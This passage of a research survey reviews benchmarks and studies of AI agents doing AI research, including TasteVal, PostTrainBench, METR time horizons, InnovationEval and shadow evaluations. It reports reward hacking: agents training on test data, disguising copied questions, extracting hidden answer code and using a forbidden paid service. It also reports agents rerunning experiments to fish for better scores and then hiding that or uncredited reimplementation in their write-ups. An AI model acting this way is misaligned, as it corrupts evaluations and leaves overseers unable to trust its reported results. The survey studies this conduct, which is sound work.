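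Both trends are real. A company that is short of processors benefits a great deal from reaching the same result in half the time, but for one that needs a better result than anyone has found, the slower trend is probably more relevant. The three-month figure rests on less than a year of releases, although it changed little when Jaffe and Sherburn varied their method. They are more confident in the trend than in any one model's multiplier.

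### Taking the score away

All of these results come from tasks with a clear automatic signal. To test how much the models depended on that signal, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks that hid the metric. The Researcher had no validation set, validation scores or scoring code. It was told that its work would be scored on hidden data, but not how the score was calculated.

On these four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, so it kept about 49 percent of its efficiency. The older Opus 4.5's multiplier fell from 0.14 to 0.057, so it kept about 40 percent. Neither drop was statistically significant. The 95 percent interval for the share of efficiency Opus 5.0 kept runs from 19 to 104 percent, so the data are compatible with both a fivefold loss and no loss.

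If the true effect is a halving, it is surprisingly small. At the recent rate of progress, models would make up for it in about three months, if progress is equally fast on tasks without a visible score. The two models lost similar proportions, which gives no sign of slower progress on such tasks, but two models are weak evidence.

The models built their own tests in almost every attempt. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and scores on that part often predicted the real scores poorly. A capable model can sometimes build a usable verifier, so verifier coverage depends partly on the model as well as the task. Building a good verifier requires some of the judgment that a ready-made score makes unnecessary.

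The human experts worked only with the score visible, so the multipliers compare a model that cannot see the metric with a person who can. People would presumably lose efficiency without the score too, in which case 0.54 understates how well Opus 5.0 would do against experts under the same conditions. But the result may overstate how well the models would do in research where the problem is not well defined. The models still had a well-defined problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn took care not to make the description so vague that luck would decide the outcome.

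### How models and experts used their experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn also had Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 final submissions from 18 models into four classes by the novelty of their ideas. A tuned submission follows an existing recipe with adjusted settings. A composed one combines published components in a new way, a modified one changes the structure of at least one component, and an invented one includes a component that is not in the literature.

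None of the 540 submissions counted as invented, and no invented results turned up in about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful attempts, including failed experiments. Until GPT-5.6 Sol, at most 1 in 30 of any model's submissions counted as modified.

TasteVal offers little evidence on whether AI models can invent new methods, because the human experts also did well without inventing any. Of the human submissions, 20 percent were tuned, 72 percent composed and 8 percent modified, and none were inventions. The tasks may not reward invention within 40 hours of processor time.

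People and Fable 5.1 differed more clearly in how they judged results. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, people in the strongest human attempts measured run-to-run noise in the first experiment and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that noise. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. People also usually changed one thing at a time and abandoned unpromising experiments early, cancelling about five per attempt. Fable 5.1 tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment and cancelled fewer than one per attempt, usually because of a bug.

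This weakness did little harm to the models' results, partly because Jaffe and Sherburn had chosen tasks with low scoring noise. The same habits would lead to wrong conclusions more often on tasks where typical gains are smaller than the noise.

More thinking between experiments may help. Opus 5.0 became more efficient as the researchers increased its reasoning effort. They then stopped it from idling while it waited for a result, unless it had already written 200,000 tokens. It began to write down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment, and read more widely. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38 at 53 percent higher cost, though the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is consistent with no improvement. If the effect is real, an AI company that is short of computing power for experiments could partly compensate by paying for more thinking.

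Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the validation scores of 1,173 experiments from the study, using the results of earlier experiments in the same attempt. They divided each error by the typical change from one score to the next. Repeating the previous score gave an average error of 0.61. A perfect predictor would still average at least 0.21 because of run-to-run noise.

The best models have closed about half the gap between those two figures. Their error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year, so better prediction probably does not explain the sudden acceleration in the compute multiplier. On the current trend, models would close 90 percent of the gap around October 2030.

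Splitting the work between two agents might have handicapped the models, since the Researcher never sees the code. Jaffe and Sherburn checked this by letting Opus 4.8 do everything itself. Its multiplier was 0.80, not meaningfully different from 0.84 under the split. Working alone, it did about three times as many training runs but scored its work half as often, and was slightly more likely to act on noise in the validation score.

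### Is this taste or optimisation?

A sceptic could say that TasteVal measures optimisation rather than taste, despite its name. Someone else has chosen the problem and defined success, scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, and everything fits on one processor. A Researcher can therefore do well by trying sensible combinations of known methods, without having to decide whether the problem is worth studying.

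Jaffe and Sherburn accept much of this. They say they measure "experimental taste", which doesn't include choosing problems. They acknowledge that the best submissions contained no novel ideas, and that progress could slow if further gains require them. On METR's 16-point messiness scale, they give their tasks an average of 7.5, compared with about 3.7 for an earlier set of METR tasks. But they scored their own tasks, and they say the kinds of messiness their tasks lack are among the most important in frontier research.

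The objection is right about choosing problems, but the tasks require more than parameter-tuning. Older models such as o1 often found one valid solution and then swept through its settings, and they finished far behind the experts. Tuned submissions were the majority only among attempts with a multiplier below 0.5. Above that, most submissions combined methods from different sources, as most human submissions did. Knowing which methods to combine and when to give up on one is a large part of what experienced researchers do.

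TasteVal would have a better claim to measure taste if people with stronger research records scored higher on it. Otherwise, beating the experts would show less about research than it appears to. Until someone tests this, it seems safest to treat the multiplier as a measure of how efficiently a model works on a good problem supplied by someone else. In extrapolating to wider forecasts, Jaffe and Sherburn assume that skill at choosing problems improves equally fast.

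Other limitations suggest the models could do better. Jaffe and Sherburn put little effort into improving the software around the models, and a budget equal to an expert's would pay for about 30 attempts. AI companies may not yet be training models for this skill directly. If they start, scores could rise faster, although a model trained on many similar tasks might improve more at those tasks than at research.

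### PostTrainBench

A finished commercial product provides a different kind of human standard. A base language model has learned to continue text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers use further training, called post-training, to turn it into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a base model, a target benchmark and ten hours on one H100. The agents could search the web and choose their own methods, but started without any training code or data. The study used four base models and seven benchmarks, for 28 combinations.

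The overall score gives more weight to benchmarks on which the official assistant versions of the models gained little from post-training:

**weight of a benchmark ∝ 1 ÷ (official model's score − base model's score)**

In the original study, Opus 4.6 did best, with 23.2 percent. The untrained base models averaged 7.5 percent, and the official versions 51.1. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports newer results for one of the base models, Qwen3-4B. The best general-purpose agent in its comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 36.5 percent, compared with 44.8 for the official version and 4.5 for the base model. All figures in the table are percentages. The last two columns cover only Qwen3-4B, so they are not directly comparable with the others.

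| Benchmark | Base models | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official versions | Qwen3-4B trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | Official Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5 | 75.9 | 85.0 | 93.5 | 84.0 |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 41.0 | 87.0 | 75.0 | 82.2 |
| Python programming | 12.8 | 24.7 | 71.5 | 56.1 | 70.1 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 25.5 | 36.2 | 30.5 | 33.3 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 18.8 | 43.3 | 27.5 | 29.6 |
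| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.0 | 29.2 | 15.0 | 26.7 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.8 | 70.2 | 13.6 | 49.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 23.2 | 51.1 | 36.5 | 44.8 |

Much of the early progress was less impressive than the averages make it look. More than a third of Opus 4.6's overall gain came from function calling, or writing correctly formatted requests to other software. About another quarter came from raising the science score from 8.5 percent to 25.5 percent, roughly the score expected from random guessing on its multiple-choice questions. Base models often score below chance because they give answers in the wrong format, and a little training fixes that.

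Rank and colleagues also tested the base models without training them, giving them only a few worked examples in the prompt, and the models averaged 18.1 percent. Qwen3-4B reached 31.7 percent this way, so GPT-5.6 Sol's ten-hour project improved on prompting alone by less than five points. Rank and colleagues expected the first 30 percent to be fairly easy and the rest to require more advanced methods.

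On a few narrow targets, agents beat the official versions. An agent using GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89 percent on function calling, compared with 67 percent for Google's own assistant version. This is an achievement for ten hours of work, since official post-training can take thousands of processor-hours. But Google wanted a model that was good at many things, while the agent could focus on one benchmark. PostTrainBench is therefore a much looser comparison with human experts than TasteVal, where people and models had the same goal.

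The pattern across benchmarks also suggests that how well AI does depends on more than whether a computer can check the answer. All seven benchmarks produce an automatic score, and competition mathematics is scored as clearly as function calling, but some skills are harder to teach a small model than others. With a good verifier, an agent can tell when it has succeeded, but it still has to find an effective training method.

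The agents also showed little variety in their methods. All of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Only agents based on Claude tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage. The agents spent most of their effort revising the data and settings. Many stopped well before the time limit, some after only two or three hours.

Later work has tried to fix these weaknesses in two ways. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that improve scores by giving agents more structure, such as a shared record of attempts or an explicit sequence of steps to follow. RSI-Dojo itself generates many post-training tasks so that a model can practise training other models.

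In *ImportAI 449*, Clark expects that within two years AI models will be able to take an objective, find a suitable open model and improve it unaided. The function calling results suggest that this is already possible for some narrow objectives, but the creative writing scores are a reason to doubt that it will soon work for all objectives.

### Reward hacking in PostTrainBench

Rank and colleagues told the agents not to train on test data, alter the evaluation or substitute another model. A separate language model reviewed each agent's code, and any attempt it flagged as cheating received the untrained model's score.

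The agents still broke the rules in several ways. Some loaded the test questions and trained on them. Others copied questions into data they described as synthetic, and one agent renamed functions, which disguised the copying. Some studied the evaluation closely and wrote training examples to match it, or used public datasets that contained versions of the test problems. One agent failed to train its model and submitted the official version instead.

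Some violations do not look deliberate. The function-calling test data is labeled "train" on the website that hosts it, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly used it without noticing the problem. This casts some doubt on that agent's 89 percent, which depends on the reviewer having caught every case. In another attempt, the same agent noted that it was not allowed to use a paid AI service to generate training data, but did so anyway after hours of failed training. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the agent could see.

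In an extended round of testing, the reviewer raised 23 flags for these violations across five agents. Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score and the most flags, with 12 in 84 attempts. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. Their data support this only weakly, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags.

Test design also seems to matter. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn found reward hacking in the final submissions of only 2 percent of Opus 4.6's attempts, and in none from Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. They attribute this partly to careful instructions and an environment that left few opportunities to cheat. The TasteVal Researcher could not write code or see the test data, while PostTrainBench agents could do both. The two studies counted violations differently, so their exact rates are not comparable.

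Fable 5.1 also mentioned a "grader" or "verifier" in about half of the 16 attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn examined for signs that it suspected it was being tested. It often responded by following a stricter reading of the rules. That is good behaviour, but it does not show what the model would do if it thought nobody was checking.

### People working with different models

In most research today, people and AI systems work together. Researchers can measure the benefit by randomly choosing the tasks on which people may use AI. METR did this with experienced open-source developers in early 2025 and found that AI tools slowed them down by about 20 percent. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the new results were unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because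 they did not want to work without AI, and they may be the ones who benefit most from it. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot study from November 2026, avoids the first problem by giving everyone an AI model. Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants to either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight active working hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-times speed-up.

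The calculation resembles TasteVal's compute multiplier, except that it compares hours of human work instead of processor time. The newer model's advantage was larger in TasteVal, where Fable 5.1, a close relative of Fable 5, was about four times as efficient as Opus 4.6. The gap may be smaller here because people made up for some of the weaker model's mistakes, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

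METR published the pilot as an unpolished research note, and its result comes from one task with an unusually clear score, the running time of a script. The pilot measures how much more one AI model helps than another, so it doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with working without AI. Keeping the task the same makes the comparison fair, but it excludes one of the main ways a better model could change research, by leading people to attempt a different project.

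## Open-ended research graded by people

Many research decisions have no automatic score, including which project to attempt, whether a new evaluation is worth using, and whether a paper answers its own question. People can grade such work, but it takes them hours or days, they often disagree, and they rarely grade enough of it for firm statistics. In studies that used human graders, agents have mostly done worse than their results on tasks like the speedrun would suggest.

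### METR's November 2026 update

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR has people attempt a large set of tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. If t is the time a task takes a person and h is the model's horizon, the usual curve is:

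**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)**

The constant β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of eight hours and β equal to 1 would complete 89 percent of one-hour tasks and 11 percent of 64-hour tasks.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time on METR's task suites at 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

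The doubling time seems to be the most robust part of this kind of analysis. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that no person finished, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons were less certain. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because the recorded times would then understate how hard those tasks are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

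Equal proportional increases in the horizon do not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. A model's horizon could therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

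Cheating causes a bigger problem. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them (with a 95 percent interval from 13 to 11,400 hours), and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The last figure is well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks, and METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Although every task was scored automatically, the result depended mainly on how people chose to treat the cheating.

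The November update also covers tasks that rely more on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. This account is second-hand, and the result depends heavily on how good a design had to be to count as useful, so it is safer to conclude only that models are weaker at designing evaluations than at coding. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

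Weakness at designing evaluations affects other research, because a good evaluation lets verifiers cover new work. An AI system that could design good evaluations could create its own practice material instead of waiting for people to do it. The models in TasteVal did build rough tests for themselves when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the metric, but they already knew what problem they had to solve.

### InnovationEval

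*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's InnovationEval, a test that falls between the speedrun and fully open-ended research. The agent has to invent a machine learning method as good as one that people have recently published. It has to come up with ideas, implement them, analyse the results and decide when to stop, but it also has a metric to improve.

The first version concerned post-training. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Agents did not have to rediscover SDPO. They had to find something that improved on a strong existing baseline by as much as SDPO did. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper, and each got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. The natural way to express the result is:

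**share of the gain = (agent's score − baseline score) ÷ (SDPO's score − baseline score)**

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 percent when Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of training time. Even this small improvement seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

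Both agents reported better results than these. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, and the best of several runs will look like an improvement by chance. According to the transcripts, both agents knew that the repeats would make their scores misleading. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described the agents' methods in detail, as if they were new and important, but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much confusion, but either way somebody had to check everything the agents reported.

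Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably come across SDPO in their training data, which should have made the task much easier because they no longer had to think of anything new. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly reimplementing SDPO, but did not say so in its write-up. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. In a separate test, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the original paper. None of the three models matched the paper's result.

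Agents in InnovationEval could train a model, read its score and try again, as they could in the speedrun, so the lack of a score cannot explain these results. One difference is that InnovationEval required a larger step. An agent in the speedrun can collect many small savings, but adjusting known methods got Sol only a small part of the way to SDPO. This fits Prime Intellect's experience with agents that had to rely on new ideas alone.

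However, a shortage of ideas does not explain why models that already had the idea fell short. SDPO works on this problem, so Fable 5.1 must have made a mistake in implementing or testing it. One of Owen's interviewees warned that an agent's error could make a good method look bad in this way. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks.

The comparison is also rather hard on the agents. People published SDPO because it worked, and nobody has counted the human projects that started from a similar baseline and failed. Owen and Bye also didn't ask a human team to invent something as good with the same 3,000 GPU-hours, and a typical researcher might have fallen well short of SDPO too. This version of the test had only one target, so we can't tell from it whether SDPO was unusually hard to match.

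Owen and Bye had to read the agents' code and reasoning to work out which gains were real, so the metric was not fully automatic. A script that recorded only each agent's best score would have rewarded the reruns and ignored the slower training.

### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, also removed the metric. In their "shadow evaluations", an agent works on the central question of a good research paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot find the answer online or remember it from training, and the graders have already spent months thinking about the question.

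The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. "Personas" is about whether one can separate a language model's personality into traits and control them by changing the model's parameters. "TabPFN" is about models that make predictions from tables of data. These models become less accurate, without warning, when new data differ from the old, and the task was to design an alarm that goes off only when the difference harms accuracy.

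Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, separate GPU credits and full access to the web. It could start helper agents, including one that reviewed drafts as a conference referee would. The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set budgets they thought were large enough for real progress.

Both papers got a clear rejection.

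| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. People fixed a bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but they did not help with the experiments. The agents did better than expected. When Kirgis and colleagues asked their collaborators for predictions beforehand, 9 of the 11 who answered this question thought the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors.

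The agents also began with sensible ideas, which both graders found similar to their own early approaches. They went wrong after their first experiments failed. The TabPFN agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, relying mostly on small tests with artificial changes to the data. It then spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no alarm of the intended kind would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts. The paper included an alternative alarm that beat two established methods on artificial data. But the alarm's score fell from 0.76 on artificial data to 0.60 on real data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

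The Personas agent had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods. It got some encouraging results from the first, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. David Africa, who graded the paper, said that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

From the agents' logs, Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures:

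- The agents misjudged what publishable research requires, and drew broad conclusions from small or hand-picked datasets.
- They did not respond creatively to criticism. They usually added caveats or narrowed their claims when they needed a better experiment.
- They did not backtrack far enough. They reran individual experiments but never started the project again with a different approach.
- They used their resources badly. Both had more than half of the model budget left at the end, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected it.
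- They drifted away from their instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which alone would have disqualified them.

Developers should be able to use automatic feedback to train agents to follow instructions and use their budgets, because a computer can easily count pages and hours. But they have no comparable signal for when an agent should give up on an approach, and an agent that never gives up would do no better than one that gives up after five hours. Training on short tasks might even encourage agents to quit early, since an agent that drops a bad idea in the speedrun loses only a few minutes.

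The researchers also repeated the TabPFN task using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. Sol spent its entire model budget in just over two days, with almost 100 hours left, because it had used most of the money testing hypotheses before it began to scale one up. It found a real dataset to work with, which was an improvement, but its failures were otherwise much the same.

In the shadow evaluation, Sol wrote down its hypotheses in advance and honestly reported a negative result, whereas in InnovationEval it reran experiments to get a better number and didn't disclose it. This may be because InnovationEval gave it a number to raise. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in the Opus 4.8 runs either, and those agents kept abandoning claims that would have made their papers more attractive. A few runs cannot establish the cause, but they suggest that a metric can make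 an agent's reports less trustworthy even as it makes the work easier to direct.

### How much two papers can show

The rejections alone say little about how often agents would succeed. Before the experiment, the collaborators' median estimate was a 30 percent chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If that were the true rate, two failures in a row would happen about half the time (0.7² = 0.49). More generally, if agents succeed with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is:

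**chance of n failures = (1 − p)^n**

At the usual 5 percent significance level, two failures rule out only success rates above 78 percent. Ruling out a success rate above 10 percent would take 29 failures in a row. More runs on the same two questions would help less than new questions, because a question that is hard for one agent is probably hard for another.

The detailed evidence is stronger, since small samples are better for learning how agents fail than how often. The papers were not close to the threshold, the graders gave specific reasons, and the same mistakes appear in the logs of different runs. If the agents had written nearly acceptable papers and been unlucky with the graders, the reviews would probably have been more mixed, with less agreement about what went wrong.

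The graders were not neutral, however. They were co-authors of the study, they knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also say that members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and that this may have affected the design. They released the reviews and the material from the runs so that others could check the grading, except for the agent's paper and detailed logs for the question that was still unpublished. A stronger check would be to mix agents' papers with early drafts by people and hide which was which, although the agents' writing style might reveal which papers were theirs.

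The experiment may also have understated what agents could do. A bug reset the TabPFN agent's session 14 times and the Personas agent's five times, and each reset erased some of the agent's working memory. The instructions required a finished paper, so an agent with no good result could not just report that. The original authors had months and used far more computing than the agents. Kirgis and colleagues reply that more time would not have helped agents that left so much of their budget unused. That is convincing for these agents, but perhaps not for ones that manage their time better.

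Newer models may well do better, since Opus 5.5 was far more efficient than Opus 4.8 in TasteVal. Kirgis and colleagues wanted to use Fable 5, but Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If those limits also applied in InnovationEval, they could explain part of Fable 5's poor result there. More reasoning also helped. In pilot runs without the extra reasoning, Opus 4.8 only skimmed the literature and produced papers that the researchers thought were too poor to send to the authors.

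Even if studies reliably showed that agents fail at this kind of research, it would be unclear how much that matters. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much progress at the leading AI companies depends on open-ended questions and how much comes from steadily improving well-defined metrics. If Clark is right that most progress comes from scaling up and fixing what breaks, agents could contribute a great deal without ever writing an acceptable NeurIPS paper.

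### Automated peer review as a verifier

If a program could judge research papers reliably, AI systems could practise open-ended research the way they practise coding. An agent would write a paper, receive a score and learn from it. Developers have therefore tried to test their systems through ordinary peer review and to build automated reviewers.

*The AI Scientist* (2024), from the company Sakana AI, describes an early such system, which generates ideas, designs experiments, writes papers and reviews them. A later version wrote three papers that were submitted in 2025 to a workshop at ICLR, another leading machine learning conference. The reviewers did not know who had written each paper. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the system's creators withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand. Intology reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted to the main programme of a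 leading language research conference, though people helped to prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

These results show that AI systems can sometimes satisfy reviewers, but peer review is a noisy measure of quality. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees assess the same papers. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions, and a repeat of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Reviewers often lack expertise in a paper's exact topic, and the conference does not expect them to check every detail.

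A noisy test is easier to pass with several attempts. If an unworthy paper had a one-in-four chance of acceptance, at least one of three such papers would be accepted 58 percent of the time (1 − 0.75³), and at least one of ten 94 percent of the time. The AI Scientist's result is more informative than most because its creators disclosed that they had submitted three papers. When a developer announces an acceptance without saying how many papers it submitted, readers can conclude very little about the quality of the system's typical paper.

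Automated reviewers are cheaper and faster than people, but they are trained models, and their judgments aren't guaranteed to be sound. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) introduces a test called ResearchArena, which compares scores from the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a free online tool, with reviews that also consider the files behind each paper. The paper concludes that nobody should trust the tool on its own. A reviewer who sees only the finished paper can assess whether the argument is coherent, but usually cannot tell whether the agent ran the experiments described in it.

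The shadow evaluations support this conclusion. The Stanford tool was the most lenient of the automated reviewers, and recommended acceptance for early drafts of papers that the human experts later rejected. Two other tools and the helper agent that acted as a referee gave much less favourable reviews. Both main agents gave too much weight to the favourable reviews and cited them in their final reports. Like picking the best of several training runs, consulting many reviewers and quoting the most favourable one tends to make an agent look better than it is.

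The stricter reviewers looked more promising. The helper agent never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections the human graders later raised. For example, both the helper and the graders complained that the research agent had hand-picked the traits it studied in the Personas paper. But the automated reviews listed serious objections alongside trivial ones, and the research agents treated them as equally important. The helper was also too generous, usually giving a "weak reject" to papers the experts rejected outright.

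Kirgis and colleagues take this as a sign that AI systems may be better at judging research than at producing it. If so, developers could use the AI reviewer as a reward in reinforcement learning, and progress might be rapid. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that this argument is flawed because both papers were bad. A reviewer that rejected everything would have had an equally good record. The reviewer would need to be given good papers too, to test whether it can recognise them. The original authors' papers would be an obvious choice, since they address the same questions.

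A reviewer that passed this test could still fail as a reward, because it would need to stay accurate as agents learned to write papers that it scored highly. Lin and colleagues' predictor of training gains stayed accurate only with regular corrections from real experiments. The nearest equivalent for a reviewer of open-ended research would be to have experts regrade a sample of papers, which would take several days per paper.

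### Two tests in alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Two studies from August 2026 tested AI systems on different parts of this research, and the contrast between them resembles the one in METR's update.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had agents at Anthropic try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Measurements could show whether a method reduced each behaviour. The agents' best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

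This result is important because it shows that agents can be good at safety research as well as at making models more capable. But people had already identified the ten failures and worked out how to measure them, so the agents had the same kind of help as in TasteVal. The hardest safety problems may be those that no existing test detects, including deception that a model has learned to hide.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two proposals for safety research is better, a judgment that has no such measurement. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals and is separate from TasteVal and *TastyBench*. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. Guessing would score 50 percent.

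With 92 pairs, the evidence that models are worse than experts is stronger than the evidence that they have any skill. A score of 60 percent is about 55 correct answers. Someone guessing at random would do at least that well about 4 percent of the time, and the best of ten random guessers would do so about a third of the time. But a judge whose true rate of agreement with the labels was 77 percent would almost never score as low as 60 percent.

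Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Two newer models scored close to chance and a third scored below it. A score slightly below chance is unremarkable, because random guessing would produce one about half the time. It is more surprising that much more capable models did no better than the older ones. Either models have improved at coding but not at judging proposals, or the newer ones have consistent preferences that differ from the experts'.

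Nobody can tell from the labels alone whose preferences are right. If two experts agree only 77 percent of the time, at least one of them is wrong about many of the pairs. Suppose that each expert independently picks the truly better proposal with probability q. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

**agreement = q² + (1 − q)²**

Agreement of 77 percent then implies that q is about 0.87. A perfect judge would match one expert's labels only about 87 percent of the time, and a model that matches them 60 percent of the time would be right about 64 percent of the time. This calculation assumes that experts make independent mistakes. Experts who share the same training and follow the same fashions could agree and still be wrong, and a model with better judgment would then score lower for disagreeing with them.

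A stricter test would be to carry out both proposals in every pair and compare the results. With 92 pairs, this could require up to 184 research projects, and someone would still have to decide which results were more valuable.

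## Observations inside AI companies

Each study so far covers one piece of research, such as a speedrun record or a conference paper. Only AI companies can see whether such pieces add up to faster progress on a full-size commercial model. But they can't run a controlled experiment, because no company has an identical counterpart that works without AI. Evidence from inside a company usually comes from comparing it with its own past, when much else may have been different.

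### METR's access to Anthropic

The most detailed outside account is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for analysing the data.

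*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which METR called its access to Anthropic unprecedented. METR's staff saw scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety.

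METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) reported the speedup without the restriction to well-specified tasks, saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That description could also include improvements in the systems' judgment.

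### Measuring the speed-up

The published estimate relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. In Epoch AI's original index, each AI model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a constant α for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The three are chosen to fit the observed scores as well as possible:

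**expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))**

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Since benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, the scale can continue after any one of them has become too easy. The acceleration is then a ratio of two slopes:

**acceleration = index points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ index points gained per year before**

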